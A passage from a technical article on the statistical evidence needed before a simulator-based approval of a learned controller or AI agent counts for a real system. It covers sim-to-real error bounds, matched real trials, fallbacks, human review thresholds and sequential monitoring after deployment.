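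The choice of divergence also matters. For the chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)² and a limit of ρ, a simulated failure rate of p allows a real rate of at most p + √(2ρp(1 − p)). With p = 2% and ρ = 0.04, this is again about 6%. But if p is exactly zero, the real rate must also be zero, however large ρ is. The divergence is infinite if anything can happen on the real machine that never happens in the simulator, so any finite limit assumes there are no such events. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024), which considers calibration data from a simulator, states this assumption explicitly. Total variation doesn't need the assumption, which is false if, for example, valves sometimes stick at the plant but never in the simulator.

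The user supplies the limit in all these methods. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), for example, assumes a bounded shift between whole trajectories and derives the consequences for its predictions. Cauchois and colleagues offer ways to estimate a plausible shift from data, but they describe this part of their method as "still heuristic", and their guarantee holds only if the chosen limit is at least as large as the true shift. If the operator assumes a limit of 0.04 and the true shift is 0.10, the threshold at the 94% level may cover only 84% of real cases.

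It is easy to choose too small a limit. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures. Models scored 3–15% below their published accuracy on one new set and more than 11% below on the other. A simulator usually matches its plant much less closely than these new sets matched the originals, so its limit should be based on comparisons with the plant.

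### Measuring the error step by step

One way to make such comparisons is to give the machine and the model the same command and measure how far apart they end up. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, with small wheeled robots on a shared test bed, the Robotarium, and with a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a simple vehicle with a speed and a turning rate. They sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and measured the difference between its actual state and the one the model predicted.

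For the Robotarium, the largest of 600 differences was 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading. By the formula for tests without failures, if more than 0.5% of all differences were larger than 0.198, the chance of seeing none that large in 600 would be below 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the model's error stays within 0.198 in at least 99.5% of draws. Akella and colleagues then added random errors of up to this size to every simulated step and searched for a controller that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated runs. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised runs on the real Robotarium and all 10 on the real four-legged robot.

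These results are encouraging, but on their own the hardware runs only show failure rates below about 7% and 26%, with 95% confidence. The argument from the measured error has some gaps as well:

- The bound covers one step, and a run can last 200. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of a larger error, 63% of such runs would contain at least one.
- The bound holds for random positions and random commands. A controller that is steering around an obstacle may spend its time where the model is worse.
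- The simulated errors point in a new random direction at every step, so they partly cancel out. The errors of a robot that always drifts to the left do not.

A single number also has to be large enough for the states where the model is least accurate. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function of the state and the action, so that the safety margin can be large only where necessary. They run a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator from many starting states with every available action, repeating each simulator run 1,000 times because its results vary. They then fit a function that bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average, and design a controller that tolerates errors of this size.

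In their main example, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier method, which ignored the randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. However, the stated guarantee of 95.95% is about the *expected* (average) trajectory, which can avoid an obstacle that some individual runs hit. The figure also looks too high, because the proof bounds the averaging error separately for each state and action, while the guarantee needs all these bounds to hold at once.

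The comparison doesn't involve a real robot, which is the more important limit for an operator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real machines to future work. Their method can therefore show that a controller designed with a rough model will work in a good simulator, but not that it will work on a real machine, which is the last and hardest step.

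### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

Measuring the simulator's error on the quantity of interest avoids having to assume any distance between the simulator and the real system. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with a method called SureSim, which builds on *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines many predictions with a few measurements that are harder to obtain.

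The researchers draw n + N test environments, such as an object to pick up and its starting position. They simulate the policy in all of them and also run it on the real robot in n of them, chosen at random. The estimate is

average simulated score in all n + N environments + average of (real score − simulated score) in the n paired ones.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. In one experiment, a robot arm trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects instead. The score ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the averages were as follows:

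| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Real score, 60 paired objects | 0.246 |
| Simulated score, the same 60 objects | 0.188 |
| Simulated score, 700 further objects | 0.174 |

The simulated average over all 760 objects is 0.175. The correction is 0.246 − 0.188 = 0.058, so the estimated real score is 0.233. The 90% confidence interval is 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. An interval this narrow would have taken roughly 80 real trials without simulation, instead of 60. In the experiments where simulation helped, it reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25% or slightly more.

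A poor simulator makes the SureSim interval wider, but the interval remains valid. This is a big advantage over methods that assume a distance between the simulator and the real system. Adding simulations helps only up to a point, though, because the researchers still have to estimate the correction from 60 pairs. In the tomato experiment, the variance of the real scores was 0.104 and that of the differences was 0.054. For large samples, unlimited simulation is therefore worth at most 0.104/0.054, or about 1.9, times as many real trials.

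Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In another experiment, a general-purpose robot model picked up objects from three easy positions and averaged a real score of 0.983. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and their differences had a variance of 0.029, about twice the 0.014 of the real scores. None of the SureSim variants improved on using real trials alone, even with matching random seeds and an average of 20 simulated runs around each real starting position.

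This case matters most for approving controllers, because a policy worth approving rarely fails. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of real episodes and 2% of simulated ones. For pass/fail results, simulation helps only if the correlation between real and simulated results is above 0.5, so just over half of the real failures must occur in scenarios where the policy also fails in simulation. If the simulator has the right overall failure rate but its failures occur in the wrong scenarios, it makes the estimate worse.

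The guarantee also requires the paired and extra environments to come from the same source, which was not quite true in these experiments. The real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen food, whereas the extra simulated ones came from an online repository and were filtered to resemble the real ones. For the general-purpose model in a harder setting, the simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. The lower score pulls the estimate down to about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the repository's objects are harder, the estimate is for a mix of objects that nobody set out to test. A plant operator can avoid this problem more easily by first drawing all scenarios from the contract distribution and then picking some at random for real trials, provided the machine can safely reproduce them.

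### Matched trials in a real home

An approval depends on a verdict rather than an average score, so the most direct measure is how often a pass in the simulator is followed by a failure on the real system. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for software agents that control home lights as *false clearance risk*, the probability that the real run fails given that the simulated run passed. It resembles the false-go rate among approvals, but it counts episodes instead of policies.

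In each trial, the researchers ran the same scenario in a simulator called SimuHome and on real lamps, and judged both runs by the same written criterion. A camera recorded whether the real lamp was on or off. Before each session, the camera had to pass a check that it could tell the two states apart. If it failed, the trial counted as an abstention rather than an agreement. The researchers threw out two early sessions under this rule, one because the camera could no longer separate neighbouring lamps at dusk and the other because midday light washed out the contrast.

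In the main light test, 240 trials passed in the simulator. What happened on the real lamps depends on what counts as success:

| Criterion | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The command's immediate completion report is correct | 240 |
| The home software reports the right state at the set time | 20 |
| The camera sees the right state at the set time | 42 |
| The lamp ends up in the right state | 0 |

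The 42 failures that the camera caught all involved commands to switch a lamp off. The check came no more than a quarter of a second later, when the lamp was still shining. A test that looked only at the final state would have missed all of them. Over the same 240 trials, the false clearance risk was 17.5% by the camera's criterion and zero by the final state.

Zhan and colleagues chose lights because a lamp that stays on for an extra fraction of a second is harmless. The same delay could matter for a heater, or for a valve that the control system reports as closed while it is still moving. A deployment contract therefore has to specify when to check a result and with which instrument, and that instrument should be independent of the software that issued the command.

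#### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They calculated failure rates by criterion, direction (on or off) and task type from nine calibration sessions with 586 trials, and froze this risk profile. They then tested it on a task they had never measured on real devices, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the gap to the real home was smaller than it would be from the simulator.

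The camera recorded 7 failures in the first 36 trials and 31 in a later set of 96, again with none in the final state. The researchers scored each prediction method with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Prediction method | First set (3 sessions) | Second set (8 sessions) |
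|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by type of task | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table of delays by device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting the pass was the worst method both times. The risk profile beat the simple failure rates in all eleven sessions, but it lost to the lookup table in seven of the eight later sessions, when curtains kept the light steady. Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorised delays work best in stable conditions and that the profile is better suited to changing ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They report p = 0.0039 for the profile's wins over the simple rates in the eight later sessions. This treats the sessions as independent, but six of them had identical results in all twelve trials. Counting those six as one leaves three distinct results and a p-value of 0.125.

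#### Agents that leave the script, and a second simulator

Matched trials require the same actions in both runs, which is difficult if a language model chooses them. In simulated tests, two agent programs running a small local model took the intended actions in only 52–88% of trials. When the researchers switched one program to Grok 4.5, served by its own provider, the share rose to 100%. The switch changed both the model and the serving system, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. A planning agent that passed this check also ran on the real lamps, where the camera detected 12 failures in 32 trials.

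Zhan and colleagues tested whether a second simulator, S5-HES, could replace some of the real trials, using 160 trials for which they already had real results. The two simulators agreed whenever both gave a verdict. S5-HES runs in steps of a tenth of a second, so it gave no verdict on the 40 trials that required a check after a twentieth of a second. Approving only what passed in both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), entirely because of the missing verdicts. Agreement between simulators is weak evidence if both leave out the same thing, in this case the time a real lamp takes to go dark. Disagreement is more informative, as with Kim's robot model, which did well in one simulator and failed every trial in another.

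Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the audit at an office and a second home and found no false clearances in the reported or final states. At these sites the software reported a new state only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras there couldn't time events within a second, so the audit abstained on the criterion that had produced the 42 failures, and the zero counts don't cover brief failures of that kind. The detailed results come from one home and a few lights, and the false clearance risk for a robot or a chemical plant could be much higher or lower.

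### Admissibility levels for learned simulators

The difficulties grow when the simulator itself is learned from data. A *world model* is a neural network that generates what would happen next, often as video, in response to a policy's actions. Engineers can check the parts of a conventional simulator against known physics, but a world model has no such parts. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the one below:

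| Level | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks realistic. |
| L1 | It responds to the policy's actions. |
| L2 | Its responses are valid within a declared range of conditions and length of simulation, and it refuses inputs outside that range. |
| L3 | Investigators can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the policy. |
| L4 | Within the declared range, results in simulation predict results in reality. |

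They think L0 and L1 give no reason to trust a safety verdict. They tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. Vista's video was closer to real footage on both visual quality measures, but the generated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of Vista's clips, compared with 54% of Epona's and 12.5% for guessing. On average, Vista's car stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. Both times are too short to judge a simple overtaking manoeuvre or an eight-hour paper-mill episode.

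Nobody has yet taken a driving world model through all five levels, and Oefinger and colleagues present L4 as a proposal. Zhan and colleagues say their work puts L4 into practice, but they used conventional smart-home simulators. L4 also requires only a *correlation* between simulated and real results, which can be high even when the results differ widely. If every policy fails three times as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation is perfect, but a policy with a simulated failure rate of 2% fails 6% of the time in reality. A high correlation is enough for choosing the best of several policies, but to approve one against a fixed limit, the operator needs a bound on the difference between simulated and real failure rates.

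### What to demand before a simulated approval counts

Matched trials can provide such a bound. A real failure happens either in a scenario that also fails in simulation or in one that passes there, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of scenarios that pass in simulation and fail in reality.

The operator can estimate the last term with a binomial test on matched pairs. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 2%, measured over a very large number of runs, and 6 of 299 real trials fail, all in scenarios that also fail in simulation. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios pass in simulation but fail in reality, so the real failure rate is at most about 3%. The 299 real trials alone would give an upper bound of 3.9%. If all six failures had been in scenarios that passed in simulation, the paired bound would be 5.9%, and the operator would get a tighter bound by ignoring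 the simulator.

Before accepting a simulated approval as evidence about a real system, an operator should therefore ask the developers for:

- matched real trials of the frozen policy, in scenarios drawn at random from the contract distribution, with a count of those that passed in simulation and failed in reality;
- real measurements from instruments that don't depend on the control software, taken at times that the contract specifies;
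- comparisons that include the actions this policy takes, since production records may not contain them;
- a declared range of conditions and episode length within which the comparisons hold;
- the largest simulator error the approval can tolerate. A policy with 3 failures in 500 simulated episodes has an upper bound of 1.5%, so at ε = 5% there is room for an error of about 3.5 percentage points.

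The simulator evidence listed in the paper-mill contract doesn't meet the first of these demands, which requires real production. If the operator relies partly on the simulator, the policy could fail at most once in 500 simulated episodes, and then none of 74 matched lots could pass in simulation but fail in reality. A direct test on the real mill needs only 59 lots without a failure, or about 20 days, and has a lower total error probability. For a 5% limit, the direct test is the better choice if the operator can run those lots safely.

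The simulator is still useful for rejecting bad policies before they reach the machine, and for testing conditions that nobody would create on purpose at a working plant, such as a large sensor error during a long delay. Approval for those conditions still holds only for the simulator. The contract should list them separately, so that the operator can decide whether to let the policy run in them or hand control to the fallback.

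## Abstaining, falling back and monitoring after approval

An operator who withholds approval still has to run the plant, so abstaining is only as safe as the fallback. The conformal guarantees don't cover the fallback's safety. In *NL2RCtrl*, the loss is 1 if the procedure issues a controller that may violate the user's requirement, and 0 if it issues none. A procedure that always abstains therefore has zero loss, however badly the plant runs without a new controller.

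### The failure rate of the whole system

A weighted average brings the fallback into the calculation:

total failure rate = share approved × failure rate of approved policies + share not approved × failure rate of the fallback.

The share of policies not approved includes both rejections and abstentions, because the fallback runs the plant in either case. In the first section's example, the procedure approved 600 of 1,000 policies, and those 600 failed in 3% of episodes. Suppose a stricter procedure approves only 300, which fail in 1.5% of episodes.

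| Fallback's failure rate | Total with 600 approved | Total with 300 approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 8% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 15% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

Stricter approval helps only with the best of the three fallbacks. In general, refusing a policy lowers the total number of failures only if that policy fails more often than the fallback. With ε = 5% and a fallback that fails 8% of the time, a plant that refuses a policy with a 6% failure rate will have more failures than if it had used the policy. Refusing may still be right if the fallback's failures are milder, but the operator can't judge this without testing the fallback under the same contract.

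Published figures for classical controllers are hard to use here. Jang and colleagues report a false-go rate of 22.3% for PID and 11.2% for robust MPC, but they don't explain what this rate means for a classical controller. If it is the share of controller settings that fail more than 5% of the time, the average failure rate per episode could be anywhere from 1.1% to 26.2% for PID and from 0.6% to 15.6% for robust MPC. If it is the share of failed episodes, the reported rates can go directly into the formula. On either reading, the figures give no reason to assume that the fallback meets the contract's 5% limit.

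The article also reports a "fallback burden" of 11.4% of episodes for DEPLOY-RL. For every method with both a burden and a coverage figure, the two add up to 100%, so the burden seems to count only abstentions. If DEPLOY-RL approved 40% of policies, the fallback would run the plant in the other 60% of cases.

Temporary handovers can also increase failures, because they tend to give the fallback the hardest conditions. The example policy in the contract section fails in 1% of normal scenarios and 12% of stressful ones, or 4.3% overall. Suppose it hands every stressful scenario (30% of the mix) to a fallback that fails in 15% of them. The overall failure rate rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.2%. The handover reduces failures only if the fallback fails in fewer than 12% of the stressful scenarios, whatever its average failure rate over the whole mix.

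Stopping the machine isn't always safe. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot crossing a crowded square. One planner stopped the robot whenever its predictions were too uncertain for it to find a clear path, and pedestrians sometimes ran into the robot. They point out that even the most cautious planner may need several time steps to change course. Tests of the fallback should therefore include mid-episode handovers from states in which the policy has already done some damage.

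### A human reviewer as the fallback

In Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the company Scale AI, the fallback is a clinician. AI agents answered questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence. The rule accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole system is

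share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate.

They randomly split 750 cases in half. On the first half, they chose the threshold that needed the least review while keeping the estimated reliability at or above 81%, five points above the 76% target. They then froze the rule and applied it to the other half. An agent qualified if the 95% lower bound on its system's reliability was at least 76%. Across 16 agents and a range of targets, 95% of the frozen rules qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

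Two of the agents had almost the same accuracy but needed different amounts of review. The counts of accepted verdicts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among accepted verdicts | 178 of 228 (78%) | 221 of 264 (84%) |
| 95% lower bound on that accuracy | 73.1% | 79.5% |
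| Lower bound on system reliability | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

For Sonnet 5, the lower bound on reliability is 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% = 82.6%, where 79.5% is a Clopper–Pearson bound on observed verdicts. The calculation treats the share of accepted cases as known, but allowing for its uncertainty would change these two bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence is a better guide to its mistakes. A randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4.

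The 90% is an assumption. No clinician reviewed the cases, so the bound covers the agents' errors but not the reviewers'. If reviewers are right 78% of the time, Sonnet 5's frozen rule still qualifies and GPT-5.4's doesn't. Chatrath and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with other assumed success rates:

| Assumed reviewer success | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
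| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the difference between the agents almost disappears. Some of the gap at 90% also comes from the limited choice of thresholds, since an agent that states only a few distinct confidence levels can't match the target exactly. Both rules exceeded the target, with observed reliabilities of about 83% and 86%.

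Assuming a constant reviewer success rate is probably too optimistic as well. If Sonnet 5 was right in 72.5% of the held-out cases, it was right in only about 46% of those it sent to review. Cases that are hard for the agent may also be hard for a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can depend on the threshold, and cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

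A system can pass without automating any decisions if its reviewers are assumed to be reliable enough. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to review, which gave it a reliability of exactly 90%. No rule in the study could have reached 95%, because neither the accepted verdicts nor the assumed reviewers were that reliable.

An operator can measure the reviewers' accuracy, rather than assume it, by having them judge a random sample of the cases that the rule sends them. GPT-5.4's rule requires them to be right at least 80.5% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, they could make at most 12 errors in 100 cases. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would pass this test about 80% of the time. Combining the test with the bound on the agent's verdicts would give a total error probability of at most 10%.

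### Releasing a new policy gradually

The operator can also hand control to a new policy in stages, as at Yokkaichi. Jang and colleagues recommend *shadow mode*, in which the new policy calculates actions while another controller runs the plant. This shows how often the two disagree, but not what would have happened if the plant had followed the new policy.

*Conformal Policy Control* offers a more formal way. It requires a safe policy whose risk is already acceptable, and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If π₀ gives the safe policy's action probabilities and π₁ the new policy's, the limited policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

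min(π₁(a), β × π₀(a)).

A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one. Suppose a controller can make a small, medium or large valve movement, and these break a limit 1%, 5% and 20% of the time. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, and the new policy with 20%, 30% and 50%.

| β | Small | Medium | Large | True violation rate | Estimate from 500 safe-policy actions |
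|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (safe policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 37% | 56% | 7% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 25 (new policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

The developers don't know the violation rates, so they estimate the risk at each β from the safe policy's record. They weight each past action by its probability under the limited policy divided by its probability under the safe one. At β = 1.5, a large movement has a weight of 6%/2% = 3. As in weighted conformal risk control, the estimate adds one unseen action with the highest possible weight and loss. The last column assumes that violations in the record occur at exactly their true rates. The search starts from the safe end and picks the last β before the estimate first exceeds α. With α = 5% and these four values, the result is 1.5.

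To run the limited policy, the controller draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β × π₀(a)/π₁(a)), and draws again if it rejects the action. At β = 1.5 it accepts every small movement, 90% of medium ones and 6% of large ones. In later rounds, the developers add the limited policy's actions to the record and can calibrate β again.

#### Assumptions and experiments

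The theorem limits the expected loss to α plus max(α, B − α) times a stability term, where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term is the average relative change in β when one observation changes. With α = 5% and B = 1, an average relative change of 2% raises the bound to 6.9%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but these take too long to calculate after several rounds, so the experiments used approximations. Like the basic conformal bounds, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

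Other assumptions are harder to meet at a plant. The developers must know how likely each policy is to take each action, and the safe policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take. An ordinary PID controller always gives the same output for the same input, so it would need added randomness to serve as the safe policy. The distribution of situations the controller faces must also stay the same, but in a continuous process a new policy changes it. Treating a whole episode as one action avoids this problem, but the weights then become enormous, as in the earlier example with 480 actions.

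None of the three main experiments controlled a physical process:

- *Medical questions.* The task was to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as its competitors. This tested the underlying risk-control method with a threshold on claims, and didn't limit a policy's actions.
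- *Choosing training data.* A model repeatedly selected new data points from three datasets, some of which an artificial constraint marked as infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at its 20% target while the prediction error fell.
- *Designing sequences.* A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial test modelled on biological design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

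An infeasible sequence wastes one trial, so a 60% limit can be sensible there. At a 5% limit, the allowance for the unseen action matters much more, and the safe policy's record may contain very few of the actions the new policy prefers. The 500 actions in the example would include about ten large movements, two of them violations.

### Controllers that adjust as they run

Lekeufack and colleagues dispense with calibration data and adjust the controller after every result:

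next setting = present setting + η × (target loss − latest loss).

A higher setting is more aggressive, and η determines the size of the adjustments. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise, and holds even if an adversary chooses them. It does require a safe setting that brings the average loss down to the target within K steps. After t steps, the average loss is at most

target + ((initial setting − safe setting)/η + K) / t.

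Suppose the target is 5%, the initial setting is 0.5, the safe setting is 0, η = 0.05 and K = 1. The extra term is then 11/t:

| Steps | Bound on average loss | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 12 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 61 |

All eleven extra failures can come at the start. Each failure lowers the setting by only 0.0475, so the controller could fail eleven times in a row before it reached the safe setting. A larger η makes the controller react faster but behave less steadily.

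The robot in the crowded square shows the same effect. Its target was an average distance of two metres from the nearest person. With η = 50, it came within 0.61 metres of someone, which counted as a collision. With η between 100 and 1,000, it had no collisions, but its closest approaches were only 1.1 to 1.3 metres. These results come from one recorded scene. On a simulated assembly line, the average rate of failed grasps over 1,000 runs stayed within the 5% target.

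These methods suit failures that a plant can absorb, such as a dropped item or a batch of damp paper. A good average over the next thousand episodes does not protect against a failure that must never happen. For such a failure, an approval test before operation, backed by an independent safety shutdown, is more appropriate.

### Monitoring an approved controller

An approved policy can become unsafe because equipment wears out, raw materials change or operators use the plant differently. The mill learns the result of every lot, so it can monitor failures directly. But repeating an ordinary significance test is a mistake, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that someone who checks a model every day at the 5% significance level will almost certainly get at least one false alarm within a year. The expected number of false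 alarms is about 18.

The operator can solve this by reversing the sequential test from the section on direct testing, so that failures raise the score. The score starts at 1, doubles after each failed lot (0.10/0.05) and falls by about 5% after each successful one (0.90/0.95). If the failure rate never exceeds 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. As before, this requires that failures don't come in runs.

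This monitor reacts slowly after a long good record. With a true failure rate of 2%, the score typically falls below 1/100,000 after 300 lots. If the failure rate then rises to 20%, an alarm takes about 154 more lots, compared with 31 for a fresh test. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test every month. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) suggests splitting the error probability over the starting times. For a twelve-month approval, each monthly test gets a twelfth of the 5% and raises an alarm at a score of 240. At that threshold, a fresh test detects a rise to 20% after about 57 lots (19 days) and a rise to 10% after about 265 lots (nearly three months).

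#### Testing for a change in the data

Changes in sensor noise or in the process model's prediction errors can give an earlier warning, before many lots have failed. A *conformal test martingale* is a sequential test of whether such data are still exchangeable with earlier data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a series of bets. Each new lot gets a score for how unusual it is and a p-value, which is the share of all scores at least as high. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects low p-values starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each lot. This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is again at most 5%.

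Suppose the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 after a change. If the change comes at the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 14 lots. After 500 normal lots, it takes about 118 more lots to reach 20, because the same bet slowly loses money while nothing changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a common method that aims to match the best constant bet. Prinster and colleagues divide the wealth among betting on low p-values, betting on high ones and not betting, and shift it between these as results come in.

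Standard martingales compare each lot with all earlier ones, including those after the change. As more changed lots enter the comparison, later ones look normal again and the evidence weakens. A frozen reference set avoids this but makes the p-values dependent. If the set contains few unusual lots, too many later lots will look unusual. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* uses a frozen set, so it reports measured false-alarm rates without proving a bound. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a bound for a frozen reference sample by accounting for this dependence in the bets.

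#### Harmless and harmful changes

A change in the data doesn't always matter. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, an alarm about the change would be unnecessary. If the patients are much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe is especially severe in children, the model may be dangerous.

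The method reweights the calibration data to adapt to mild changes in the inputs, and raises an alarm when reweighting is no longer enough. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm goes off but the second martingale detects no change, the likely cause is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, as with the new microbe. At the mill, the same pattern might point to a worn valve, where the sensor readings look normal but the paper responds differently.

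Another approach tests directly for an increase in risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's average risk over all steps since deployment, which is slow to reflect late problems. If a policy fails in 3% of its first 900 lots and 8% after that, the average passes 5% only after another 600 lots, or 200 days. Tests that restart regularly are better at catching deterioration late in the approval period.

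### Recalibration, renewal and expiry

The response to an alarm should depend on which monitor raised it. A clear rise in failures is a reason to hand control to the fallback at once. A change in the inputs may justify only an investigation or a new direct test under the changed conditions.

Recalibrating the approval rule can change the verdict on policies already in use, though it doesn't make them safer. If new data lower the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, a policy with a certifier score of 0.12 no longer qualifies. The operator should recheck every approved policy after each recalibration.

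How much work a change requires depends on what has changed. Chatrath and colleagues leave the design of monitoring to others, but they do set out when an approval needs new evidence:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Reliability target, cost or assumed reviewer success | Choose and check the rule again from stored results |
| Definition of success | Rescore stored runs if they contain the necessary data; otherwise rerun them |
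| Agent, tools, environment or kind of case | Run the agent again and repeat the full procedure |

This is a good reason for the mill to store the weight and moisture for every minute of each test episode, not just a pass or fail. But recalculation can be abused. An operator who relaxes ε after an alarm so that the policy passes has chosen the limit to fit the data. A new test after an alarm also counts as another attempt and needs its own share of α.

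Because monitors can miss small changes, an approval should expire on a set date even if no alarm goes off. After twelve months, the mill has results from up to 1,095 lots, which is more evidence than the original 500 episodes and comes from the real machine. If lots are independent, 42 or fewer failures would show with 95% confidence that the year's average failure rate was below 5%.

A yearly average can hide a bad final month, so the operator should also look at recent lots separately. The policy's record also excludes the periods when the fallback was in control. If the policy hands over whenever conditions get difficult, a year of success is little evidence of how it would cope with them. The operator should also track the share of time under the fallback. Suppose the policy fails in 2% of lots and the fallback in 8%. If the fallback's share grows from 5% to 30%, the mill's total failure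 rate rises from 2.3% to 3.8%, although neither controller has got worse.
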